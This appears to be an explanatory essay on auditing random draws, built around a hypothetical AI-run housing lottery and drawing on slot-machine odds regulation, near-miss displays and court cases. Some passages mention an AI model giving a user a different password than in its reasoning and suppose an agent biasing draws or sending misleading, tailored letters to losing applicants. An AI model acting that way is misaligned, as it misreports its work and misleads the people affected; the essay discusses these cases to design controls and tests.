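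In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried to get fairer numbers without an outside tool. They first asked six models for random strings of characters, and all six failed a test of uniformity. Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters.

Their method therefore has the model write two strings of 16 characters, shuffle each, and compare them position by position. The model writes 1 if the first string's character has the higher code number and 0 otherwise. The 16 digits form a binary number from 0 to 65,535, which the model divides by 65,536 to get a result between 0 and 1. A preference for certain characters should affect both strings equally and so largely cancel out.

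The cancellation is incomplete because ties count as 0. If t is the chance that two characters match, the chance of a 1 is (1 − t)/2, which is 45 percent when characters match one time in ten. The first digit decides which half of the range the result falls in. If the city used these results to pick from its list, applicants in the first half of the list would get 55 percent of the picks.

The method still beat the alternatives in most tests. For uniform numbers from Claude Opus 4.6, it cut the average KS statistic from 0.717 to 0.141. With samples of that size, a fair generator would stay below about 0.096 in 95 percent of tests. Guo and colleagues argue that relying on an outside RNG only hides a model's inability to sample. That concern is reasonable in research on what models can do, but an applicant for a flat needs a fair draw, whether or not the model could have made it alone. The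 researchers also warn that the method is predictable to an informed attacker and must never be used where money is directly at stake.

### Keeping the model out of the draw

It is safer for the agent to call a tested RNG and have no control over the result. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in an older study, *Evaluating the Quality of Randomness and Entropy*, that models gave more random results when they could use outside tools. Zhao and colleagues likewise conclude that applications requiring statistical guarantees need external tools.

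For the housing lottery, the city would first finalize and number the list of 5,000 applicants. The agent could then send one command to a selection tool, specifying only the list. The agent could not supply a seed, change the number of winners or leave anyone out. The tool would draw 200 names and reject a second request for the same lottery. If the tool failed, the draw would stop until a city official decided what to do.

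The tool should also write the log, in a place where the agent cannot edit it. Every call, including failed ones, would get an entry with the time, the version of the tool, a fingerprint of the applicant list and the result. An agent's own account is weaker evidence. In one of Irregular's tests, for example, GPT-5.2-Codex gave the user a different password from the one in its reasoning. For the same reason, the tool should send the winners straight to the system that prints the letters, instead of having the model copy out 200 names. Even with a complete log, applicants would need a public commitment made before the draw to check for themselves that nobody had discarded a draw.

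An agent under these limits adds little to the draw, because an ordinary scheduled program could start it just as well. The agent would be more useful for work around the lottery, such as answering applicants' questions or noticing missing documents.

### When the agent writes the drawing code

A city might also want the agent to write the selection code. This removes the model's learned probabilities from the draw only if the code calls an RNG. Irregular found passwords that models had made up in the programs and configuration files they wrote. A reviewer would therefore have to check the code for a hard-coded seed, or even a hard-coded list of winners.

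The reviewer must also check which RNG the code calls. According to Zhao and colleagues, the usual practice is to have a model write Python code that uses a library such as numpy.random. NumPy's generators are made for simulations and statistics and are not cryptographically secure.

Other mistakes concern the selection itself. If the code made each of its 200 picks from the full list, it would choose some people twice and produce only about 196 different winners on average. A common faulty shuffle goes through the list and swaps each name with one from any position. With three names, there are 27 equally likely series of swaps but only six possible orders, and 27 is not divisible by six. Three orders therefore come up 5 times in 27 and the other three 4 times in 27. A tester who ran the code 10,000 times on three names would easily detect this bias, so practice draws should include very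 short lists as well as full-sized ones.

On the day of the draw, the agent must run the exact script that the tester examined, so testers also need to try the agent with reworded instructions and tools that fail halfway. Even if it used the approved script in all of 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. A technical barrier gives better protection. The selection script could run on a separate server that digitally signs its results, and the letter system could reject any list without a valid signature, such as 200 names the agent had made up.

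## Checking the odds and auditing payouts

A signature on the city's results would show which script ran, but the approved script might still give the wrong odds. Casino testers calculate a game's theoretical return to player (RTP) from its rules before anyone plays it. Once the game opens, the operator or the regulator can compare that figure with the money paid out.

### Calculating payback from the reels

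A simple slot machine might cost $1 a spin and have three identical reels. Each reel can come to rest at 10 positions, called stops, which show one seven, two bells, three cherries and four blanks. The random number generator (RNG) picks one stop on each reel, and every stop is equally likely. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible combinations. To count the winning ones, the tester multiplies the number of matching stops on the three reels.

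| Result | Combinations | Prize | Total paid if each combination comes up once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sevens | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | $200 | $200 |
| Three bells | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | $50 | $400 |
| Three cherries | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | $12 | $324 |
| Anything else | 964 | nothing | $0 |

The machine takes in $1,000 and pays out $924, so its RTP is 92.4 percent.

The tester cannot get these numbers by looking at the machine, because a virtual reel sets the true odds in a modern slot machine. A virtual reel is a list of stops in software, usually longer than the visible reel. Suppose the manufacturer keeps the visible reels but gives each one a virtual reel of 20 stops, with one seven, four bells, six cherries and nine blanks. Bells and cherries come up as often as before, but sevens come up half as often. Three sevens now appear once in 8,000 spins on average, and the RTP falls to 74.9 percent.

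Real machines show similar differences. In *Slot Machines* (2007), Harrigan describes a reel on which the top symbol fills 2 of the 22 visible stops, or 9.1 percent, but only 2 of the 64 virtual stops, or 3.1 percent. Another game has five virtual reels with 45, 35, 35, 25 and 45 stops. That makes about 62 million combinations, of which four win the jackpot, so the odds are 1 in 15.5 million.

A tester could do the same kind of calculation for an AI agent that sets odds if the agent records its weights before the draw. Suppose it gives 1,000 overcrowded families twice the weight of the other 4,000 applicants, and ordinary software then draws 200 winners one at a time. Each overcrowded family has about a 6.6 percent chance of winning, and every other applicant has about a 3.4 percent chance. The ratio is slightly less than two to one because winners leave the draw. If the agent instead made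 a new judgment about each family during the draw, the tester would have no table of weights to use in the calculation.

### Minimum payback and rare jackpots

The altered machine would fall a tenth of a percentage point short of Nevada's 75 percent minimum payout. The state requires the percentage to be "mathematically demonstrable", so a manufacturer cannot rely on a good record of past payouts. A draft from the Nevada Gaming Control Board (2025) extended the minimum to new games other than gaming machines, which would include table games. The Nevada Gaming Commission (2026) adopted the new section in February.

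Gaming Laboratories International's draft of GLI-19 also sets a minimum RTP of 75 percent for games in which players bet against the house, unless a regulator chooses another figure. Each type of wager must meet the minimum separately. A game that paid back 95 percent on $5 bets and 70 percent on $1 bets would fail, whatever the average. For games that involve skill, the laboratory assumes the best possible strategy, so a poor player may get back less than 75 percent. For jackpots that grow as people play, it uses their lowest possible values. The draft lets regulators allow a lower RTP for games such as electronic scratch tickets, but players must then see the figure.

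A minimum RTP does not guarantee that players win often. A $1 game whose only prize was $75 million, won once in 100 million plays, would have an RTP of 75 percent. The GLI draft therefore has a separate rule for very rare top prizes. An advertised top award must come up at least once in 100 million games on average, unless the game prominently displays the actual odds or a message that they are longer than that. The Nevada Gaming Control Board uses the same threshold but requires games with longer odds to display the actual odds.

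If players can win the top award only in a bonus round, GLI's calculation includes the chance of reaching that round. If one game in 200 leads to a bonus round and one bonus round in a million awards the prize, the odds are 1 in 200 million. The threshold is still very high, since a machine played 4,800 times a day would take 57 years to reach 100 million games. Under either rule, the odds of Harrigan's 1-in-15.5-million jackpot could stay secret, as odds in video games sometimes do.

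### How far actual payback can stray

Actual RTP is the total won divided by the total wagered. Nevada's machines record these amounts on meters called "coin out" and "coin in". If the theoretical RTP differs by more than 4 percent between types of wager, the machine must meter each type separately and calculate a weighted average theoretical RTP. For example, if players put three-quarters of their money on bets that return 88 percent and the rest on bets that return 96 percent, the auditor should compare the actual RTP with 90 percent.

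The auditor can calculate how large a difference from the theoretical figure to put down to luck:

tolerance = z × σ / √n

Here, n is the number of wagers and σ is the standard deviation per wager, which measures how widely the results of single wagers spread around their average. The value of z depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95 percent. The formula assumes that wagers are independent and equal in size, and that the odds do not change during play. Other rules restrict such changes.

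The standard deviation comes from the same pay table as the RTP. The tester squares each prize, multiplies it by its probability, adds up the results and subtracts the square of the RTP. The square root of what remains is the standard deviation. For the original version of the invented machine:

σ² = (1 × 200² + 8 × 50² + 27 × 12²) / 1,000 − 0.924² ≈ 63.0

σ ≈ 7.9

The standard deviation is therefore about 8 times the wager. If the auditor wants a margin of 1 percentage point at 95 percent confidence, the number of spins is:

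n = (1.96 × 8 / 0.01)² ≈ 2.46 million

At 4,800 spins a day, one machine takes about 512 days to reach 2.46 million spins. Narrowing the margin to half a percentage point would take four times as long, or 5.6 years. A casino with 100 identical machines could pool their results and collect 2.46 million spins in about five days.

Even an audit of 2.46 million spins may miss a faulty machine. If the machine's true RTP were 1 percentage point too low, the measured RTP would fall outside the tolerance only about half the time. The auditor would need about 5 million spins to detect the fault 80% of the time.

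Rare jackpots are even harder to audit. If the odds of a jackpot are 1 in 15.5 million, there is about a 94 percent chance that a million plays will produce none. An auditor who saw no jackpot could not tell whether players had been unlucky or a programming error had made the jackpot impossible to win. A tester could find out by reading the code and the reel lists.

### Live monitoring in Britain

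Online gambling companies can collect enough data much faster, because thousands of people may play the same game at once. Britain has required them to monitor their games' performance since September 2016. The Gambling Commission's *Live return to player performance monitoring of games of chance* (2021) explains how, using the example of a game with a theoretical RTP of 91.68 percent. Players stake £1.2 million in a month and win £1.085 million, so the actual RTP is 90.42 percent.

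The game has a standard deviation of 5.6. Over 400,000 bets, the tolerance at 95 percent confidence is about 1.7 percentage points, so the game could return anything from about 89.9 to 93.4 percent without raising an alert. The same shortfall would raise an alert if it persisted for about 760,000 bets.

Players usually bet different amounts, which makes the result less certain than the formula suggests. If 90 percent of bets were £1 and the rest were £5, the correct tolerance would be about a third wider. The Gambling Commission recommends measuring each main stake level separately where possible, which can also expose a fault that affects only certain stakes.

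Combining the RTP figures for different versions of a game can also hide errors. If a mobile version took a fifth of the money staked and paid back 5 percentage points too little, the combined RTP would fall by only 1 point. The regulator has seen games with faults only in the mobile version, introduced when developers adapted an older version, though it does not say whether live monitoring found them. The guidance therefore calls for separate measurements wherever differences between versions could affect fairness.

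RTP is the wrong measure for some games. Returns in blackjack depend partly on how well people play, so the guidance recommends checking how often each outcome occurs instead. In virtual horse racing, an operator can check whether each horse wins as often as it should. Large jackpots may be too rare for a useful RTP measurement, but the operator can still check their frequency and average size.

At the 95 percent level, a fair game will fall outside the tolerance in about one measurement in 20. The Gambling Commission lets operators use a higher level, up to 99 percent, and notes that one failure does not prove a fault, although repeated failures might. One of its suggestions is a daily measurement of the previous 30 days of play. But consecutive measurements would then share 29 days of data, so one unusual weekend could cause a long series of failures. An operator investigating an alert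 should also look at periods that do not overlap.

The Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* requires companies to monitor games for both underpayment and overpayment. They should measure popular games more often and, wherever possible, use an automatic process that raises alerts. New contracts between game suppliers and online casinos must specify who does the monitoring, and the Commission includes this monitoring in the annual audit of games testing.

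It is hard to tell how many faults this catches. According to the Gambling Commission's *Reported incidence of gaming system faults*, companies reported 54 faults in April to June 2024 and 370 in July to September 2025. The annual total rose from 194 in 2023 to 344 in 2024. The regulator wants the number to fall, but acknowledges that more reports can be a sign of better monitoring. Companies also learn of faults from player complaints and from developers who find old errors while updating a game, according to the regulator, and the totals do not separate these from faults that monitoring found.

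Some faults do not affect payback. The Gambling Commission's *Stakelogic BV Executive Summary* describes an online slot that, from October 2021 to October 2025, broke the rule requiring at least 2.5 seconds between the start of one game and the next. Even a perfect payout audit would have missed this breach, because a game can run too fast and still pay the right percentage.

### Machines that test themselves

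British monitoring alerts a person, who can investigate before acting. Nevada also requires some machines to test themselves and stop automatically. Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's current standard, a machine with a hardware RNG must run a chi-square test on its latest 10,000 outcomes. If it fails twice in a row at the 95 percent level, it must stop and wait for an attendant.

Gaming Laboratories International generally advises against such continuous tests because a threshold strict enough to catch real faults would cause too many false alarms. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technology Division Technical Policies* (2012) contained an earlier form of Nevada's rule, which required a new test after every 10,000 outcomes. On that schedule, a fair device that produced 4,800 outcomes a day would stop by mistake about once every 2.4 years, and a casino with 1,000 such devices would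 have more than one false stop a day.

The test would also be slow to find a small bias. If a device had ten outcomes that should be equally likely and one came up 5 percent too often, the device would fail only about one test in six. It would run for about three months on average before two failures in a row stopped it. GLI's objection is therefore strongest for large fleets of machines. It is weaker against British payback monitoring, which raises an alert without stopping the game.

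Nevada has another automatic check for machines that involve skill. The machine must compare its actual and theoretical payback every 10,000 games, and stop if they differ by more than 4 percentage points three times in a row. This limit is the same whatever the game's standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 1, chance alone would almost never produce such a difference. If it were 8, a fair game would exceed the limit about 62 percent of the time, and would have a 23 percent chance of failing its first three checks. The British method is better in this respect because its tolerance depends on the game.

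### Auditing the housing draw

The city could apply the same method to its lottery by counting how many flats went to a particular group. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 applicants live in one district. In a fair draw for 200 flats, they should receive 40 on average. The standard deviation is:

√(200 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 4,800 / 4,999) ≈ 5.5

The last fraction is included because nobody can win twice. At the 95 percent level, the tolerance is about 11 flats either way.

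If the district received only 30 flats, a quarter fewer than expected, the shortfall would not be significant at the 5 percent level, although residents might reasonably suspect that something was wrong. A fair draw would miss the expected number by at least 10 flats, in either direction, about 9 percent of the time. The result would be just significant if the auditor had decided beforehand to test only for a disadvantage to this district, but choosing that test after seeing the result would make false alarms more likely.

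The audit would also miss many unfair draws. If an agent had cut each resident's chance by a quarter, the test would detect it a little less than half the time. The test is even weaker for smaller groups. A group of 50 applicants would win two flats on average, but a fair draw would leave it with none about 13 percent of the time, so even excluding the whole group would not look suspicious. If an official rigged the draw for one friend, the win would look like any other, because each applicant has a 4 percent chance in a fair draw.

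Pooling several draws makes a consistent bias easier to find. The table assumes that every draw has the same number of flats and applicants, and that the group makes up a fifth of the applicants each time.

| Draws pooled | Flats expected for the group | Tolerance at 95 percent confidence | Tolerance as a share of the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10.9 | 27% |
| 4 | 160 | 21.7 | 14% |
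| 10 | 400 | 34.4 | 9% |
| 100 | 4,000 | 109 | 3% |

If the group received 300 flats over ten draws when it should have received about 400, luck would be extremely unlikely to explain the shortfall. An auditor can also combine draws of different sizes by adding their expected numbers and, separately, the squares of their standard deviations.

A city that held one lottery a year would need ten years to collect this evidence, and would probably have replaced the AI model several times by then. Several cities using the same version of the agent could find a bias sooner by pooling their results. But if the agent favoured a group in one city and disadvantaged it in another, the errors could cancel out in the pooled data, just as combining results from the desktop and mobile versions of a game can hide a fault in the mobile version. Pooling also would not expose a single draw rigged for a friend.

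Auditing results is therefore a weak safeguard for one-off allocations, and the city would have to rely more on checking the selection tool and the records of each draw. Nevada's machines must keep details of at least the last ten games, including the wagers, the outcome and the credits won, so an inspector can compare a disputed payment with the pay table. The city could similarly detect even one missing applicant or wrong letter by comparing all the eligible applications with the numbered list used in the draw, and the 200 selected names with the letters it sent.

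## Near misses and other misleading displays

A letter rejecting an applicant for a flat can be correct about the result and still mislead them about how likely they were to win. Slot machines have misled players in a similar way for decades by showing near misses, which are losing results that look close to a win, such as two sevens and a blank. Some near misses happen by chance, but a manufacturer can make them far more common without changing how often the machine pays, so a payout audit would not detect the change.

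### Nevada approves virtual reels

A mechanical slot machine with three reels of 22 stops has 10,648 possible combinations, so on average it must pay its top prize at least once every 10,648 plays. At 5 cents a play, that many plays would bring in only $532, so a $2,500 jackpot would lose money. A computer with longer virtual reels removes this limit. Inge Telnaes, who received an influential patent on the method in 1984, wrote that it allowed a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has".

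Harrigan used transcripts of public hearings to trace how Nevada came to accept the idea. In 1983, Elsinore asked the Nevada Gaming Control Board to approve a machine with virtual reels. The company had been testing 44 five-cent machines at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas for almost three months. Each reel had 88 virtual stops, which makes 681,472 combinations. If only one of them won the jackpot, a machine would take in about $34,000 for every jackpot it paid, easily enough to cover a jackpot of $2,500.

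Competitors warned the Board that the machines would mislead players. Bally, a large manufacturer, objected to a reel that showed four sevens but played as if it had only one. Colin Foster of Casino Electronics had seen the $2,500 jackpot at the Four Queens and assumed the casino had made a mistake, because ordinary reels could not support such a prize. He had told his mother-in-law to play that machine, and now thought the casino owed them their money back.

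International Game Technology (IGT), the other large manufacturer, was worried about near misses. Its lawyer, Raymond Pike, said it would be false advertising to show jackpot symbols just above or below the payline more often than the computer selected them. The payline is the line across the window where matching symbols must land to win.

Bally said it would design such machines if the Board approved them, and Pike said IGT would also want to offer the extra symbols if the rules allowed it. Elsinore's machines did not have the extra symbols, and the Board approved the request unanimously. Board member Hyte thought there might be "a perception problem, not necessarily a deception problem". Hyte also opposed labelling machines with their odds, because that would take away the mystery.

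### The Universal case

A few years later, the Japanese-owned manufacturer Universal went further with machines that first determined at random whether the player had won. If the player had lost, the program selected a losing combination from a table, often one with jackpot symbols on the payline. This was a secondary decision, a choice about what to show after the outcome was fixed.

After hearings in 1988 and 1989, the Nevada Gaming Commission ordered Universal to alter its machines. These made up nearly 10 percent of the state's 122,000 slot machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*. In October 1988, the Los Angeles Times had described a variation on Universal's video machines, in which a player who bet on two of five lines could see a jackpot on the three they had not bet on. Atlantic City had banned the near-miss machines by then.

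Ed Allen, the head of Nevada's gaming laboratory, argued that a sophisticated player should be able to work out the odds by counting the symbols on the payline. Suppose a seven lands on the payline of each of three reels once in 20 spins. A patient observer can multiply 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 and correctly estimate that three sevens come up once in 8,000 spins. If a secondary decision adds sevens to the losing results until each reel shows one every five spins, the same method gives odds of 1 in 125, even though the true odds are still 1 in 8,000.

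Pike admitted at the hearing that IGT's own machines had "subliminal inducements" above and below the payline, which he had called false advertising six years earlier. But he said IGT had not "toyed with the pay line". Universal's lawyer, Frank Schreck, saw no real difference between the two practices and accused IGT of stirring up feeling against a Japanese rival. Schreck had a point, because both practices suggest that a jackpot is closer than it is. Allen's test still gives a reason to treat them differently, because only extra symbols on the payline stop a careful observer from working out the odds.

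The Commission voted 4 to 1 against Universal. It gave the company until the end of the year to alter the machines and let casinos keep using them unaltered until then. Robert Peccole, who voted against the order, found it odd to declare the machines basically illegal and then leave them in front of the public for months.

Nevada then rewrote its regulations to bar machines from making "a variable secondary decision which affects the result shown to the player". When Harrigan examined the regulations in 2007, they mentioned neither virtual reels nor the kind of near miss that IGT had admitted to. Nevada's current ban on misleading displays is broad enough to cover such near misses in principle, but the state had tolerated them for about two decades by the time Harrigan wrote.

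### Near misses without a secondary decision

Manufacturers can produce these near misses by clustering, which means assigning many stops on the virtual reel to the blank spaces on either side of a jackpot symbol. Harrigan describes a real game whose virtual reel has 72 equally likely stops. Only one stop puts the top symbol on the payline, but ten others put it just above or below.

| Virtual stop selected | On the payline | Position of the top symbol | Chance per spin |
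|---|---|---|---|
| 24 to 28 | Blank | Just below the payline | 5 in 72 |
| 29 | Top symbol | On the payline | 1 in 72 |
| 30 to 34 | Blank | Just above the payline | 5 in 72 |

The effect is much stronger across several reels. If three reels all had this arrangement, 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations would show three top symbols in a row just above the payline, and another 125 would show them just below. Only one combination would put them on the payline, so the player would see the row just off the payline 250 times as often as on it. If the blanks on either side of each top symbol had one virtual stop each, the ratio would be only 2 to 1.

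The machine picks a stop at random and shows exactly what is there. It makes no secondary decision, so it complies with the rule that Nevada wrote after the Universal case. A designer made the misleading choice earlier, when laying out the reel.

At the hearings, a lawyer for the Board wrongly defended near misses above and below the payline as a consequence of offering bigger jackpots. Harrigan shows that virtual reels make long odds possible, but only clustering puts so many jackpot symbols next to the payline. A Board member had correctly explained in 1983 that virtual reels alone do not. The jackpots were not always large, either. Harrigan found the prizes for four games with virtual reels, and each paid 1,000 credits or less for a one-credit bet, which a mechanical machine with 10,648 combinations could also have offered.

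Some regulators have tried to limit how often near misses appear. A 2007 draft of Ontario's standards allowed jackpot symbols to appear next to the payline of a single-line game up to 12 times, on average, for each time they landed on it. The 72-stop reel, with a ratio of ten, would pass. Australia and New Zealand instead had a general rule that the display must not mislead players or improperly indicate a near miss. A laboratory can check Ontario's limit by counting stops, but applying the Australian and New Zealand rule requires someone to decide what "improperly" means.

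Gaming Laboratories International's *GLI-11* (2000), an old edition of its standard for casino machines, removed a 9-to-1 limit on the award symbol ratio. This ratio compares how often a top symbol appears beside the payline with how often it lands on it. The company dropped the limit because it "inhibited one type of technology disproportionately to all the others". The 72-stop reel would have met the limit anyway, because the industry counts each side of the payline separately, which gives that reel a ratio of 5 to 1.

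The same edition has a rule headed "No Near Miss", which bans secondary decisions. The rule is supposed to prevent machines from simulating near misses in which the top symbol rarely lands on the payline but often appears above or below it. Clustering produces the same result without a secondary decision, so the rule could not prevent these near misses.

The July 2026 draft of Gaming Laboratories International's GLI-19 keeps the ban on secondary decisions in almost the same words as Nevada's. It goes further by also forbidding games to create false expectations by showing near misses for an advertised top prize or a bonus round at a frequency "greater than would naturally occur under the game's mathematics or rules".

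It is unclear whether the draft rule covers clustering. A manufacturer could argue that the virtual reel is part of the game's mathematics, so any near misses it produces occur naturally. A regulator could reply that surrounding a jackpot symbol with extra blanks creates the kind of false expectation the rule forbids. The rule would be easier to enforce if it named a standard for comparison, such as a reel with one virtual stop for each blank next to a jackpot symbol.

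### Do near misses keep people playing?

The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot makes people more likely to play again, at no cost to the machine's owner. In 1967, Strickland and Grote found that people played significantly longer when near misses showed winning symbols on the first two reels and a different symbol on the third. Reid ran a similar study in 1986 but did not find longer play.

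Later results, which Harrigan also reviews, were just as mixed. A 2003 experiment by Côté and colleagues on real video lottery terminals found that near misses increased playing time. In a 1996 roulette study by Chantal and Vallerand, people persisted longer when 30 percent of results were near misses, but 45 percent had no more effect than none. One explanation is that players who see too many near misses stop taking them as a sign of a coming win.

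Ghezzi, Wilson and Porter ran three experiments with simulated slot machines in 2006 and concluded that the near-miss effect was either very elusive or overstated. Their participants played for points instead of money, and in the first two experiments they won 40 percent of the time, far more often than on a real machine. The failure to find an effect might therefore be weak evidence about casinos.

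A more careful test in 2020 also went against the theory that near misses increase persistence. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch reviewed the research and ran new experiments with pigeons and people. They measured how long the subjects kept responding after the rewards stopped, and compared near misses with losses that looked nothing like a win. Near misses did not make either species persist longer.

The evidence that near misses prolong play is therefore weak. It also has little bearing on clustering, because many of the early experiments tested a mismatched third reel instead of jackpot symbols above or below the payline. The narrower claim that near misses affect how people see a loss has better support. In a 2004 study by Dixon and Schreiber on a real slot machine, every participant rated near misses as closer to a win than other losses.

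That narrower finding is enough to justify a rule against manufactured near misses. A display that makes a random loss look almost like a win gives players a false idea of the game, whether or not they then play longer. It would be harder to justify the rule as a treatment for gambling addiction.

### Losses presented as wins

Modern slot machines often let players bet on many lines at once. Suppose a player stakes 5p on each of 20 lines, £1 in total, and one line pays 40p. The player has lost 60p, but the machine may flash and play a tune as though they had won, which hides the loss more completely than a near miss does.

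Since 31 October 2021, Britain has banned online slots from using sounds and lights that make a loss feel like a win, according to The Independent's *Gambling companies ordered to slow down addictive online slot machines*. The Gambling Commission justified this ban, and those on automatic play and very fast spins, by citing evidence that such features increase the risk of harm. In 2023 it proposed extending the ban on celebrating "false wins" to all online casino products, according to CMS Law-Now's *Gambling White Paper Consultations* (2024). Its revised rules on online game design took effect on 17 January 2025, according to the law firm Wiggin.

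A ban on celebrating payouts smaller than the stake is much easier to test than a ban on near misses. The tester forces the game to produce every possible payout and checks which ones trigger a celebration. To test for near misses, someone has to decide how close a losing result looks and how often it should occur.

The Gambling Commission announced new standards for physical gaming machines on 30 September 2026, following its *January 2025 Consultation on proposed changes to the Gaming Machine Technical Standards* (2025). New machines will have to prompt players to set limits on time and losses before they start. Evans (2026) reports in *Personal limits to be mandatory in new gaming machine standards* that players can choose limits of up to 60 minutes and £450, or accept default limits of no more than 20 minutes and £150. The requirements take effect in stages from March 2027 to October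 2028.

The standards also require machines to show the player's net position on screen, which is total winnings minus total stakes (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*). This does not stop a machine from presenting a 40p payout on a £1 bet as a win, but the player can see at once that their balance for the session has fallen by 60p.

New Category B machines, which include those in British casinos and betting shops, will also have no turbo or slam-stop features. Turbo speeds up the game. Slam-stop lets players stop the reels, which can make it seem that their timing affects the result even though the RNG has already determined it. Existing machines are exempt, so the features will remain in use until operators replace those machines.

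### When the screen and the RNG disagree

The machines described so far show the correct outcome in a misleading way. Sometimes the display is wrong, and a regulator or court must decide whether the player gets what the screen showed or what the RNG selected.

In December 2001, Arthur Miles was playing a slot machine in Nevada when three jackpot symbols stopped with only their bottom portions on the payline. No bells rang, and the machine did not lock as it would after a jackpot. Miles agreed that the RNG had not produced a winning combination but argued that the displayed symbols should decide the result.

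In *Miles v. International Game Technology* (2007), the Nevada Supreme Court ruled against a player, holding that the random number generator determines the outcome and the reels merely represent it. An inaccurate display might breach the regulations, but it would not turn a loss into a win. Text on the machine also made payment conditional on validating the win, which involved checking the machine's record of the numbers selected. An earlier case had established that the law presumes players know the gaming regulations, though few casual players are likely to have read them. Those regulations include the rule that a random selection process determines results.

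The difference was far larger in *Snow v. Mandalay Bay Resort and Casino*, a 2006 Nevada Supreme Court case. Terri Snow won a jackpot on a 25-cent machine in July 2000. The display at the top showed about $1,105, but when an employee inserted a card to verify the win, another display showed $42,987,000. Investigators traced the larger number to two incompatible pieces of software, one of which sent badly formatted data to the other. The manufacturers later reproduced the error. A reading taken three hours before the win showed a jackpot of $1,051.85, and Snow received $1,105.

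The casino had failed to report the dispute to the regulator, and Snow complained that it had not preserved the evidence. She cited a 2002 Mississippi case in which the court ruled for a player after casino employees had handled the machine and someone had destroyed surveillance tapes. The Nevada court distinguished the two cases because it had evidence from outside Mandalay Bay's control, including the regulator's laboratory investigation. This is another reason to keep a lottery agent's log where neither the agent nor its operator can change it. If the only record of a disputed draw comes from the party accused of the error, a court may not accept it.

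An English player, Corrine Durber, did better. In October 2020, she played Paddy Power's online game Wild Hatter and won a spin of a jackpot wheel. The wheel stopped at the Monster Jackpot, displayed on the screen as £1,097,132.71. Paddy Power paid her £20,265.14, the smaller Daily Jackpot that its random number generator had selected.

The High Court's *Durber v PPB Entertainment Limited* (2025) traces the error to 1 September 2020, when someone at the company that hosted the game linked the two jackpots to each other's symbols. Paddy Power called this a mapping error. It affected only the display, so the server still paid the amounts that the RNG selected. The company did not learn of the mistake until 23 October, five days after Durber played. A player who won the Monster Jackpot during those weeks would have seen the wheel stop at the Daily one.

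Paddy Power relied on two clauses in its general terms. According to the law firm Harris Hagan, one made the RNG's result prevail over anything shown on screen, and the other excluded liability for system or communication errors. But under the game's rules, players were to spin the wheel to determine which jackpot they won, and the company's terms gave those rules priority in any conflict. According to Cooley's *The Million-Pound Question (Revisited)*, the court held that players win what the screen shows them. The BBC's *Gardener wins case against Paddy Power over £1m prize* reported that Durber was entitled to the full amount.

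The judge also considered the two clauses unusual and onerous, and found that they were not part of the contract because Paddy Power had not drawn enough attention to them. Hill Dickinson's *Exclusion of liability* (2025) notes that these comments were obiter, meaning that the decision did not depend on them and they do not bind later courts. English courts do not always hold operators to what the screen shows. Mishcon de Reya's *A tale of two jackpots* (2025) compares Durber's case with Parker-Grennan v Camelot, which the lottery operator won although that case also involved a £1 million animation that did not match the RNG's result.

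The Nevada and English results conflict less than they appear to, because both depended more on documents that existed before the game than on any general principle about screens and random numbers. In Miles, the regulations and the words on the machine supported the RNG's result, while in Durber the most specific rules supported the result shown on the wheel.

A payout audit could not have caught the error in Wild Hatter, because the payments matched the RNG's results. A tester could easily have caught it by forcing the game to award each jackpot in turn and checking where the wheel stopped. The error would have appeared on the first spin for either affected jackpot.

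Before its housing lottery, the city should therefore publish a rule stating which record decides who gets a flat. The best choice is the signed result from the selection tool, because money alone cannot fix a mistaken letter. Paddy Power could pay Durber without taking anything from another player. If the city sent 201 winning letters for 200 flats, it could honour the extra letter only by finding another flat or taking one from a real winner. The city should print this rule on the entry form, rather than deep in the terms, so that applicants see it.

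### What an agent may tell losing applicants

Suppose the agent writes to a losing applicant, "You were very close this time." That is false in the city's draw, because the tool chose 200 people and no losing applicant came closer than any other. The agent might write this because people often console each other that way, but the applicant could reasonably conclude that they have a better chance next year.

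Nevada's ban on secondary decisions does not work well here. A language model writes the letter after the draw and makes a new choice with each word. The ban covers every letter, even an honest one, if word choice affects "the result shown to the player", but it does not cover the phrase "you were very close" if the result means only whether the applicant won.

The draft GLI-19 rule has a different difficulty. A tester can calculate how often a jackpot symbol should appear above the payline, but no pay table gives a natural frequency for the phrase "very close". In a simple draw, the natural frequency of a near miss is zero, because under the rules an entry can only win or lose. That is a starting point for a rule that a laboratory could test.

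The rule could require any claim about the result or the odds in a message about a draw to follow from the signed record or the published rules. A message could then call a loss close only if the published rules attached some consequence to the applicant's position. For example, if the city kept a waiting list in case winners turned down their flats, the agent could tell someone that they were first on it. Many selection programs rank all 5,000 applicants internally and take the top 200. If the city then discarded the ranking, the agent could not tell number 201 that they had nearly won, because their position had no effect.

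The British rule on false wins suggests another condition, that the agent may congratulate an applicant only if the record shows that they have won a flat. A letter saying "Congratulations, you have a place on our waiting list" could mislead someone who is 3,000th in line about their chances. The letter could instead give the applicant's position and the number of people on last year's list who eventually received a flat.

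Any statement about the future should also follow from the rules. The GLI draft forbids games from implying that a feature is building towards a win when each result is independent. Under a similar rule, the agent could not suggest that an applicant's luck was bound to change, or that entering again would improve their chances, unless the city gave extra weight to people who had lost before.

A laboratory could test these conditions in three stages. It would first run mock draws and have reviewers compare every claim in the letters with the record. If they found no false claims in 300 letters, the error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, as with the 300 trials of the selection script. At that rate, 48 of the city's 4,800 losing applicants would receive misleading letters. If reviewers found no false claims in 3,000 letters, the limit would fall to about 0.1 percent, or five letters.

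Next, the laboratory would keep the record the same and change only the applicant's name, personal details or previous correspondence. The letter's tone might change, but its claims about the result and the odds should not. An agent would fail if it told desperate applicants they had come close and told others they had simply lost. This test covers only the version in the laboratory, so an agent that learned to tailor its messages or offers to each person would need further checks after certification.

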